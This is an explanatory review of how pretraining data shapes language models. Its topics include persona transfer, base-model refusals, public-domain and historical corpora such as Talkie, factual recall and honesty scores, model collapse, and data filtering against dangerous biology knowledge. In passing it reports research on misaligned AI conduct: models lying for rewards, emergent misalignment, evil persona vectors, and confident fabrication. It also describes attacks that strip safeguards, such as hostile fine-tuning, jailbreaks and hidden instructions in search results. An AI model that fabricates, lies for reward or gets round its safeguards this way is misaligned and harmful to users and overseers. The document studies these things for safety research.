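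A model can learn to identify itself as another model from the style of that model's text alone. *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* describes fine-tuning models on answers to 1,000 everyday questions, after removing every mention of an AI model or company. The base model OLMo-3-32B called itself Claude 2.8% of the time after training on human answers, and 52.8% after training on Claude Sonnet 4's. Rewriting the Claude answers in "caveman" English nearly eliminated the effect in two of three models tested.

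This works across model families because the student learned to associate the style with Claude's name from text about Claude in its pretraining data. Pythia, whose corpus predates ChatGPT, showed no such effect. The explanation fits persona selection better than it fits Cloud's theorem, and it suggests how a textbook corpus could affect a model's character. A new model trained on a lot of GPT-4o's prose, along with web pages about ChatGPT, might take on other traits those pages associate with ChatGPT.

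The inheritance can be shallow, though. A Qwen model that had learned to call itself Claude in 40% of answers still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China every time. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it?* tested Kimi K3, which introduced itself as Claude in four of ten runs one day in July and in none three days later. Telling Kimi K3 that it was Claude barely changed its style or conduct. It rarely lied for a reward, but GPT-5.2 also rarely lied, so the similarity to Claude may only reflect that many developers aim for a polite and honest assistant.

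### Refusals and opinions

Models may also copy refusals, which would be more useful than copying names. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that three base models refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90% for the finished versions. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 often refused in the wording of a chatbot, and their training corpora were recent enough to include ChatGPT's output.

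But LLaMA 1, trained on text from before ChatGPT, also refused about half the requests, usually in short, blunt statements. The older Pythia refused 13%. A model can therefore learn to refuse from human text, in which assistants and employees sometimes decline to do things, and pick up the chatbot's phrasing later. Training on model-written text doesn't reliably produce refusals either, since the base model Phi-2 refused hardly any harmful requests. A model asked to write a chemistry chapter has little reason to refuse, so text generated this way would contain few refusals to learn from.

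Political leanings are also poor evidence that models were trained on text from the same generator, because different collections of human writing can lean the same way. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) examines three model families whose corpora don't overlap, and concludes that shared training data can't be the only cause of the political skew it observed.

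### Choosing a generator

Several studies have come close to pretraining models on the same topics written up by different generators, but they measured how good the text was as training data, not how the resulting models behaved. *BeyondWeb* (2025) found that web pages rewritten by phi-4, Mistral, Llama and OLMo models all improved training. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) trained about 200 models and found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama was no better as a generator than one with 8 billion. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares generators from six families. Giving the models from any of these studies identical post-training and a set of safety tests would cost far less than pretraining new models.

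In a smaller-scale experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a model on documents about compassion for animals and report that the choice of generator substantially affected their results. The content that a developer requests can matter more than the choice of generator. For *Alignment Pretraining*, the same two generators, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, wrote both the positive and the negative documents. The two sets of documents still had opposite effects, so any traits inherited from the generators were too weak to cancel the effects of the content.

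A well-behaved generator with good instructions can pass on good conduct in post-training. Minder and colleagues found that a model resisted jailbreaks far better after training on their generator's answers than after training on answers from public datasets. Askin and colleagues found that aligned teachers almost completely repaired misaligned students, while misaligned teachers only partly corrupted aligned ones. They suggest that the students' earlier safety training may explain this asymmetry. A model at the start of pretraining has had no safety training, so it might learn bad conduct as readily as good.

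A flawed generator poses a greater risk the more widely it is used. *BeyondWeb* used phi-4, which was trained on text from GPT-4o, as one of its generators, so a model could pick up GPT-4o's tendencies without being trained directly on its text. If many developers rely on the same few generators, their models may share blind spots, and a jailbreak that works on one may work on the rest. This differs from model collapse because a shared blind spot can spread even if no rare content disappears.

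Using several generators from different families would reduce the influence of any one model's habits. Developers can also test how a generator behaves before using its text, though a good result is only partly reassuring. When Tang and colleagues varied where their teachers' training documents mentioned a favourite animal, teachers with about equally strong preferences passed them on to very different degrees.

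## Is licensed or public-domain text safer?

A developer who wants to avoid a generator model's habits can train on human text instead, and can limit it to text that the law clearly allows. But whether text is legal to use doesn't determine whether it is harmful. A corpus limited this way could include the tenant's post about prawns if it came from an openly licensed forum, and would usually leave out a modern textbook on tenants' rights because the publisher still holds the copyright.

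Selecting text by copyright status also favours old books, because American copyright expires by date of publication. A public-domain library therefore contains many authors who took empire and racial hierarchy for granted, and few of the later authors who argued against them. It can also include material like the 1920 postcard of the Duluth lynchings. But government documents and openly licensed scientific papers are eligible too, and most of those are civil. Whether licensed text is gentler than web text therefore depends on the mix of sources.

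### What the open collections contain

The largest English collection of openly licensed and public-domain text is the Common Pile, which Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Common Pile v0.1*. It holds 7.6 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, parliamentary debates, computer code, books published before 1929 and transcripts of over a million YouTube videos. The team accepted only licences that let anyone use and change a text for any purpose. Unlike phi-4's corpus, which relies heavily on text written by language models, the Common Pile avoids such text because nobody has settled whether a developer may openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

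The collection includes informal and sometimes impolite text, such as chat logs from the Ubuntu software community going back to 2004 and GitHub comments where programmers argue about code. It also includes the abstract of every paper on a large preprint server as of late 2024, so filtering by licence doesn't remove modern discussion of AI, including research on models that deceive people.

Kandpal and colleagues filtered the text for toxicity and trained two 7-billion-parameter models, both called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The 1-trillion-token model beat older models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the benchmarks. Both are base models, and there is no official assistant version on which to test jailbreaks. The team tested the models' knowledge, reasoning and coding, but not toxicity or refusals.

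The team also trained identical models of 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora, some openly licensed and some scraped from the web, and compared their exam scores. Testing whether licensed text is safer would also require giving the models identical post-training and then running safety tests, steps that phi-4's controlled runs also lacked. Minder and colleagues measured differences in values between models of that size, although they used more than three times as much text.

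Common Corpus, from the French company Pleias, is about as large as the Common Pile but covers more languages, so it has much less English. *Common Corpus* (2025) acknowledges support from the French Ministry of Culture, among others. Kandpal and colleagues criticise the corpus for not retaining full licensing information for every document. Pleias has trained small models on the corpus, with up to 3 billion parameters.

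KL3M has the strictest rules. It excludes text under the licence that Wikipedia uses, which requires anyone who adapts a text to share the result on the same terms. As a result, according to Kandpal and colleagues, it consists almost entirely of government documents. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) reports over 132 million documents from 16 sources and presents the collection as a way to reduce the risk of copyright and contract claims. A corpus of regulations and official notices should contain few villains, but it also lacks many conversations in which people help one another. The project offers conversational data for later training stages, which could partly fill that gap.

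Apertus, a pair of Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, follows a looser rule. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) call the models "open and compliant" in *Apertus*, but compliance here mainly means excluding websites whose owners have opted out of AI crawling, even if the crawl came before the opt-out. Copyrighted pages can stay in if their owners have not objected. The developers also filtered out toxic text and personal data, but Moskvoretskii and colleagues still found a usable evil persona vector in the 8-billion-parameter model, as they did in OLMo 3. Respecting opt-outs evidently leaves enough bad behaviour in the corpus for a model to learn what it looks like.

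### Finding prejudice in old newspapers

Pleias had to deal with old text early, because the first version of Common Corpus came mostly from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century books and periodicals. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) describe the company's approach in *Toxicity of the Commons*. They first tried an existing toxicity classifier built for the modern web. It did badly, giving high toxicity scores to text with many capital letters, which are common in old newspapers, and to words such as "fear" and "army". Lists of banned words would have failed too, because in one newspaper collection "bitch" appeared often and always meant a female dog or other animal.

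The team therefore built its own classifier. People rated a handful of passages from 0 to 3 on violence and on each of four kinds of prejudice: race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. A score of 0 covers neutral mentions, and 3 covers open incitement or claims that one group is superior. The team then looked for a language model that agreed with these ratings. Claude 3 Haiku often refused to rate a passage or rated it too harshly, while GPT-3.5 was too lenient. Llama 3.1 agreed best, so the team used it to rate 2 million passages in nine languages. They trained a much smaller classifier, Celadon, on some of those ratings. Celadon is over 40 times faster than Llama, fast enough to run on a whole corpus.

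Llama gave most passages a score of 0. Violence was the most common problem, partly because Llama flagged almost any description of a violent event. Each of the other four problems generally appeared in fewer than 5% of passages. That is less prejudice than one might expect in Victorian newspapers, but the team deliberately set a high threshold, and a training set of billions of passages would still contain a lot of it.

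What happens to a passage depends on its total over the five problems. The texts below are invented, but the rules are the team's.

| Invented text | Scores above zero | Total | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a battle | Violence 2 | 2 | Kept unchanged |
| Editorial preaching hatred of immigrants | Origin 3 | 3 | Warning added |
| The same, with a call for a mob to attack them | Origin 3, violence 3 | 6 | Warning added |
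| The same again, hinting that their religion is backward | Origin 3, violence 3, religion 1 | 7 | Rewritten |

For the middle group, Llama writes a content warning, in the same language as the passage, explaining why the passage might be harmful. For the worst group, it rewrites the passage to remove the toxicity while keeping as much of the style, tone and wording as it can. If a passage contains nothing but hatred, Llama may turn it into an argument against hatred.

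Arnett and colleagues had two reasons not to delete these texts. Digitised public-domain text is scarce compared with web text, so heavy filtering could leave too little to train on. They also wanted to preserve the historical character of the collection. Adding a warning to a text preserves more of that character than rewriting it does, since a nineteenth-century editorial rewritten to argue against its author's views is a false record of the period.

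The thresholds depend on a total score, so a text that is extreme in one or two ways gets only a warning, while one that is moderately bad in many ways is rewritten. Yet a pure call for racial violence seems at least as worrying for an assistant's character as a text with several milder prejudices. Celadon's errors make this worse, because when it misjudged a harmful passage it tended to score it too low. Its accuracy was between 70% and 75% for each type of problem, after weighting so that the many harmless passages didn't dominate.

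The team describes data curation as lowering a model's prior for toxic behaviour, which is close to an alignment prior. The paper shows how to find and change toxic passages, but the team didn't train a model on the treated text, so it didn't test whether these changes improve a model. SafeLM later provided some evidence for the general approach, though on modern web pages. Pleias has since moved partly to synthetic text with SYNTH.

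The Common Pile's developers took a simpler approach and deleted text that classifiers flagged as toxic. Those classifiers were trained on a public set of toxic internet comments, but the collection includes pre-1929 books and centuries-old court opinions. If they make the same mistakes as the classifier Arnett and colleagues tried, they would catch insults but miss a politely worded essay arguing that other races are inferior. Nobody seems to have checked how much such writing remains in Comma's training data.

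### Models that stop in 1930

Several developers have gone further and trained models only on old text, without trying to clean up its opinions. The largest such model described in 2026 is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report in *Introducing talkie* that they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose the date because American works published before then are in the public domain.

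Talkie is interesting for alignment because its corpus should contain no chatbots and no modern writing about AI. A date cutoff is much more thorough than the crude filter that Tice and colleagues applied to web text, but it doesn't remove every story about dangerous machines. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which robots exterminate humanity, appeared in English in 1923, though an earlier cutoff would exclude even that. *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?* (Wilkowski, 2026) discusses a newer model whose knowledge stops in 1913 and whose makers designed it to resist modern language. Such a model should describe a computer as a person who does calculations.

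Evidence about Talkie's values is mostly anecdotal. Levine and colleagues warn that its output reflects the culture of its sources and can offend users, but they report no measurement of prejudice. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* compares it to "an educated gentleman of the high imperial era", well read and full of bad ideas. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, its answers treat a second world war as unlikely and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and penny novels.

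*Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes training a model with 340 million parameters on text from before 1900, using about $80 of computing. Constantin expects the model to produce material that is toxic by today's standards, and did nothing to prevent this because alignment would take a lot of work and ruin the historical accuracy. That is reasonable for a model meant to reflect the past, but it makes projects like this one a poor guide to what a developer could achieve with old text and a serious attempt at safety.

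In *Who does Talkie say it is?*, Breen asked Talkie "Who are you?" while strengthening or weakening individual neurons. The replies included an Egyptian sin-cleanser, a water-hen and Rebellion personified. This fits the view that a model draws its characters from its corpus, and Talkie's corpus has no AI assistant character for it to use. But the site highlights strange replies, and an AI system picked some of them because they were surprising, so they show the range of characters Talkie can produce, not how often it produces them.

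### How the present gets back in

Post-training a historical model on ordinary example conversations would teach it to sound like a modern chatbot. Levine and colleagues instead began with questions and answers extracted from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias of the period.

That was not enough to make Talkie follow instructions well. In the next stage, Talkie answered new prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, and the team trained Talkie towards the ones Claude preferred. Claude's average rating for instruction-following rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. In the last stage, Claude Opus 4.6 held long conversations with Talkie, and the team fine-tuned Talkie on a selection of them. Levine and colleagues describe the finished model as made without modern chat transcripts, which is hard to reconcile with fine-tuning it on conversations with Claude.

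The team acknowledges that feedback from a modern model inevitably makes Talkie less true to its period. After this training, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters answered in listicles, the numbered lists common on today's web. A judge can therefore pass on a style without writing any of the answers, and it could pass on other preferences in the same way. If the finished Talkie is less bigoted than its sources, or declines to help with a murder, Claude's preferences may be the reason. The team hopes eventually to use historical models as judges.

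Modern facts also get into the training text, because old documents can carry the wrong date or a recent editor's introduction. The team built a classifier to remove anachronisms, but the 7-billion-parameter version still had information about Roosevelt's New Deal, and the larger one has some about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the war. Traditional software makes many errors when transcribing scanned pages, while newer AI systems make fewer but can also insert modern facts. Anyone who uses Talkie to study a world without AI should first check what information it has about computers.

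### A test that Talkie makes possible

There appears to be no published jailbreak or emergent-misalignment test of Comma, Talkie or the other historical models. For Talkie, Levine and colleagues have already trained a "modern twin", a base model with the same architecture and the same amount of computing but trained on web pages. The project's download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, offers both base models for controlled comparisons. Researchers could give both the same post-training from period manuals, without Claude, and then compare them.

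The simplest first step would be to measure how often Talkie's base model refuses harmful requests, which would need no post-training. LLaMA 1, whose corpus predates ChatGPT, refused about half of a set of harmful requests as a base model. If Talkie's base model refused at a similar rate, that would be good evidence that a model can learn to refuse from books and newspapers written long before chatbots existed. The requests would have to be ones a reader in 1930 could understand, such as how to forge a cheque or poison a relative.

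A test of emergent misalignment would need similar care. Insecure code wouldn't work as the harmful training data, because the historical models can write only one-line programs or make small changes to examples. Bad career advice, which corrupted OLMo 3, would work better. The usual scoring would also mislead. One corrupted model in *Alignment Pretraining* produced an answer that men should make most decisions, and the judge's criteria treat such answers as a sign of misalignment. Talkie might well give the same answer before any harmful training. Researchers would have to measure how far that training changes its answers, as the EMERGE benchmark does, and separate inherited prejudice from newly malicious answers, such as advice to hire a hitman.

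Talkie also scores below its twin on standard tests, even without questions about later events. In the team's experiments, models trained on text from traditional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Weak models sometimes resist a jailbreak only because they lose track of it, so a fair comparison would use a less-trained version of the twin whose scores match Talkie's.

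## What knowledge is lost, and does ignorance protect?

Talkie's knowledge ends at a known date, so its users know roughly which questions to avoid. The gaps in a textbook-trained model such as phi-4 are harder to see because the model does well on exams. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, phi-4 scores 56.1 and its teacher, GPT-4o, scores 50.6. But on short questions about obscure facts, phi-4 scores 3.0 and GPT-4o scores 39.4.

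### Short factual questions

The second pair of scores comes from SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand questions, mostly on obscure facts from Wikipedia. One asks how many more votes one candidate won than another in the 1906 Bodmin by-election. Abdin and colleagues published these results in December 2024:

| Model | MMLU exam | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| phi-4 (14B) | 84.8 | 3.0 |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 77.9 | 7.6 |
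| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.9 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.8 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.3 | 10.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.3 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4o | 88.1 | 39.4 |

phi-4 nearly matches models five times its size on the exam but comes last on obscure facts. Size can't explain why it trails Qwen2.5-14B and Phi-3-medium.

In August 2025 OpenAI tested gpt-oss without web access on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. It reported right and wrong answers separately, so the remainder is the share of questions a model didn't answer.

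| Test and model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, gpt-oss-120b | 16.8% | 78.2% | 5.0% |
| SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b | 6.7% | 91.4% | 1.9% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 23.4% | 75.0% | 1.6% |
| PersonQA, gpt-oss-120b | 29.8% | 49.1% | 21.1% |
| PersonQA, gpt-oss-20b | 15.5% | 53.2% | 31.3% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 35.6% | 36.1% | 28.3% |

OpenAI attributes the gap between gpt-oss and o4-mini to size. Size clearly matters, since the larger gpt-oss model got two and a half times as many SimpleQA questions right as the smaller one. The training data's focus on science and code may have contributed too, but these figures can't separate the two causes.

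### When a lower score is more honest

phi-4's score isn't a percentage of correct answers. It is an F1 score, which combines the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, c, with the share it attempts, a:

F1 = 2c / (1 + a)

On this scale gpt-oss-20b would score about 6.8 and gpt-oss-120b about 17.2. The formula barely rewards a model for admitting that it doesn't know. Abdin and colleagues illustrate this with two invented models:

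| Invented model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 6% | 94% | 0% | 6.0 |
| Usually declines | 3% | 3% | 94% | 5.7 |

Most people would rather use the second model, though it scores lower.

phi-4 moved in this direction during post-training. Its developers had GPT-4o turn real trivia questions into plausible ones that nobody could answer, for example by replacing Amelia Earhart with an unknown "Edgar Greenwood". GPT-4o also wrote replies that a model might give if it didn't know an answer and preferred to say so. With this training, phi-4 attempted fewer and fewer SimpleQA questions.

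Phi-4 probably lost some knowledge as it became more honest. By the formula, its score of 3.0 means it answers between 1.5% and 3% of the questions correctly, however many it attempts. The base model scored higher than Qwen2.5-14B's 5.4. If the base model attempted nearly every question, it got more than 5.4% right, and post-training removed over two-fifths of its correct answers. Some of those answers were lucky guesses, but probably not all of them.

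Phi-4 scored 3.0 on SimpleQA, down from Phi-3-medium's 7.6, but much of the drop probably came from declining to guess. The drop is therefore poor evidence that more synthetic text reduced the model's factual knowledge. Before post-training, phi-4 scored only 0.7 to 1.5 points below Phi-3-medium on TriviaQA, an easier set of trivia questions.

phi-4 still invents facts. Abdin and colleagues concede that when someone asks "Who is X?" about a made-up but plausible name, it sometimes supplies a biography. In a discussion on the model's download page, phil111, in *I Don't Understand This Model*, complained that phi-4 never once admitted ignorance in private tests about films, music and other popular subjects. Another user objected that this contradicted the developers' own chart. Both could be right, because a model that has learned to decline SimpleQA-style questions might not decline a request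 for a story about a celebrity.

### Where the facts go

Controlled runs give better evidence that training on synthetic text reduces a model's factual knowledge. The phi-4 team trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone, repeating each source more than 20 times. It beat Phi-3-medium by 12.1 points on a coding test but scored 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA. When half the training text was web pages rewritten by a model, the TriviaQA gap shrank to 7.7 points.

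The team's 7-billion-parameter runs are better evidence of the cause because they differed only in their data mix. A mix of synthetic text and filtered web pages scored 10.6 points higher on TriviaQA than a mix of synthetic text and rewritten pages. Rewriting may drop details that look incidental, such as a vote count. The rewritten collection was also less than a quarter the size of the filtered web collection, so it probably covered fewer facts to begin with.

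A model generally needs to see a fact several times, preferably in different words, before it can recall it reliably. A generator model tends to write what is most likely, so a thousand chapters on rental deposits might all explain receipts and never mention the rule that applies in one small town. The generator also can't pass on facts it never learned, and may invent others instead. Giving it a human document to work from helps because the document supplies the rare facts.

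### Model collapse

Rare facts appear even less often in model-written text, and repeated rounds of training on such text can remove them. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) reports that models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lost information about the original data.

A simplified example shows how this can happen even without any preference for common text. Suppose one document in a corpus of a million gives a by-election result. A model learns the exact proportions of the corpus and writes a million new documents for its successor. The chance that none of them contains the result is:

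(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%

A lost fact can't return, so the risk that it has been lost grows with each round and reaches about 73% by the fifth. If developers keep the original document in every corpus, the fact can't disappear from the training text.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models did not collapse when synthetic text accumulated alongside the original human text instead of replacing it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, but cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable.

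Researchers disagree about whether mixing human and synthetic data is enough to prevent collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one result in which collapse persisted in mixtures, and an argument that accumulating data only delays it. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as the human share shrinks towards zero. Without those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily quickly.

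The dispute is partly about what counts as collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* lists at least four related phenomena, from errors that grow without limit to the amplification of earlier models' quirks. A corpus can prevent runaway errors and still somewhat reduce model quality. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating synthetic data produced a worse final model than training on real data alone.

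phi-4's gaps aren't a case of repeated collapse. Its corpus contained trillions of tokens of human text, and most of the loss in the controlled runs appeared after a single round. The danger grows when developers use models like phi-4 to write the next corpus, as *BeyondWeb* did, especially if they discard the human originals.

### How much synthetic text is too much?

The largest controlled study of a single round is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, by Kang and colleagues. They trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They mixed unfiltered web pages with one of three kinds of text generated by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, then measured how well the models predicted human-written text from many sources.

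| Synthetic text | Used alone | Best share in a mix |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages rewritten as clear prose | No better than web text | About 30% |
| Web pages rewritten as questions and answers | No better than web text | About 50% in small runs, about 30% in larger ones |
| New textbook chapters | Clearly worse than web text | Often under 5% in small runs, more in larger ones |

With large amounts of training data, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same prediction accuracy five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training data that was one-third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but data that was two-thirds textbooks never did. The 30% figure is approximate because the detailed search tested 20% and 50% but nothing between them.

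These results are evidence against a corpus made only of textbooks, but they don't show that phi-4's 55% was a mistake. Microsoft chose its mix by exam scores, whereas Kang and colleagues measured how well models predicted human text, a test that favours training on human text. Their web pages were also unfiltered, which made them weaker training data than the selected pages phi-4 used. The study tested neither factual recall nor safety, so its best mix for prediction may not be the best for an assistant.

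In the study, rewritten text caused no visible decline, but the textbook mixes showed some of the losses that collapse theory predicts. Synthetic text also had a slightly narrower vocabulary than web text, which fits the trivia results, although counting words can't show which facts are missing.

### Why missing facts matter for alignment

Gaps in a model's knowledge do the most harm when the model fails to detect them. If a tenant asks how many days a landlord has to return a deposit, a model that never learned the local rule can say so and suggest a tenants' advice service, or it can invent a deadline that causes the tenant to lose the money. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b and o4-mini both declined fewer than 2% of the questions, so confident guessing isn't limited to models with a narrow corpus, though a model with more gaps has more occasions to guess.

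Missing knowledge can also distort moral judgement. A model that doesn't know a slang term may miss a threat, and one that knows little about a custom may mistake it for abuse. Even a model trained to be kind may give harmful advice if it doesn't know that two common medicines are dangerous together.

Search tools can supply missing facts, and OpenAI and Abdin et al. both recommend them. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a browser. But phi-4 is somewhat worse than competing models at using search results. On a test of answering questions from a large set of retrieved Wikipedia passages, it scored 58.1, compared with 62.2 for Qwen2.5-14B and 65.8 for GPT-4o-mini. Searching also exposes a model to text that strangers control, which may contain hidden instructions. This is a particular concern for gpt-oss because it is weak at keeping to a developer's instructions.

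### Ignorance on purpose

Some facts are better left out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that never reads about dangerous biology stays ignorant after other people fine-tune it. They used a public set of questions on "proxy" knowledge, which is related to biological threats but isn't itself dangerous.

The filter has two stages. First, a language model listed terms that indicate the target subject, drawing on about 24,000 scientific documents, and a program searched the corpus for them. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept without further checks. A small classifier then checked the rest and removed those it classified as being about the target subject. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed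 every document with at least two terms, about 8% of the pretraining text.

The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. A model could score 46% on the original four-choice questions by picking the longest answer, so the team removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. It also ran a version of the test in which the model never saw the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of common sense, reading and subjects other than biology.

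The team then attacked the models by training them on 305 million tokens of the missing material over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much training as models with the best existing post-training safeguards. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity on a forbidden subject. Even harmless training on Wikipedia text quickly undid it, but the same training did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. SafeLM's refusals, by contrast, weakened after training on school maths problems.

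Ten thousand steps isn't a large obstacle in itself. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who can run it could run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be the bottleneck. The dataset they used and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous dataset would probably require rarer expertise.

The protection fails when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and put a scientific abstract containing the answer in each prompt, and the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements filtering, but no combination withstood both fine-tuning and a prompt that contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document may not need much help from the model. Still, a more capable model could explain or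 combine documents that the person couldn't, and tests on these small models can't measure how much that would help.

The team also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the target documents with false information, then added them near the end of training. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores. The false documents may have taught the models enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better. Rewriting improved SafeLM's behavior, but it is riskier than deletion when the aim is to keep a model ignorant.

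gpt-oss is a reminder that a filter doesn't guarantee ignorance. OpenAI removed hazardous biosecurity material from its corpus, yet after OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to simulate an attack, biology was still the model's strongest area among the risks it tested. The model stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high risk. But it could browse the web in some of these tests, and OpenAI released no unfiltered twin, so the effect of the filter is unknown.

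### Filtering a few words at a time

If a harmless page contains one dangerous sentence, a whole-document filter must either keep the sentence or remove the entire page. Models learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Rathi and Radford, therefore removes individual tokens. It uses medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tries to remove medical knowledge while preserving neighbouring subjects such as biology.

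A small classifier marks the medical tokens. In the gentler version, the model can read them but doesn't learn to predict them. In the stricter version, a blank marker replaces them. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared their predictions of medical text with those of unfiltered models. The largest model with blanked-out tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents was equivalent to using about one-thirtieth of the computing. The advantage grew with model size.

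The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Their scores fell slightly in biology and not at all in other subjects. They often answered medical questions with nonsense, and one began by explaining that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Models can confidently make things up about topics deliberately removed from their training data, just as they do about topics missing by accident, unless post-training teaches them to decline.

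After Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions, the one with blanked-out tokens refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests more often. The model trained without medical documents refused both kinds of request at similar rates. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily tell words it was trained on from words it wasn't. Most insults, by contrast, use ordinary words, which may be why filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognising it.

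The filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily permit one and forbid the other. Filtering also removes knowledge that has good uses, and few people want an assistant that knows no medicine. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a full one, which a developer could make by training the filtered model on the removed material. They also warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

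### A missing fact is not a missing disposition

A model gives useful help with a crime only if it is willing to help and knows how:

P(useful help) = P(complies) × P(knows enough, given that it complies)

Refusal training makes a model less willing to help with harmful requests, but hostile fine-tuning can easily reverse this. Filtering reduces the model's knowledge, which takes far more data to restore. Filtering is therefore valuable for open-weight models when a crime depends on rare technical knowledge. It doesn't prevent harms that require only common knowledge, such as deception, bullying, bad career advice, or hiding prawns in a curtain rail to rot.

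O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the corpus, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. When they attacked SafeLM's models, the filtered versions weren't consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than the unfiltered ones. Rathi and Radford are more hopeful and expect their results to extend to filtering for character. The evidence so far supports O'Brien and colleagues. In *Alignment Pretraining*, harmful fine-tuning still corrupted the model trained without discussion of AI.

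Textbook training mostly removes harmless facts. phi-4 has lost facts about by-elections and film stars but kept graduate-level science, which is more likely to include dangerous knowledge. A classifier that scores educational value might even favour a clear account of a dangerous laboratory method. A developer who wants to keep hazardous knowledge out of a textbook-trained model would still need a separate filter for it, applied to both the human text and the generator model's output.
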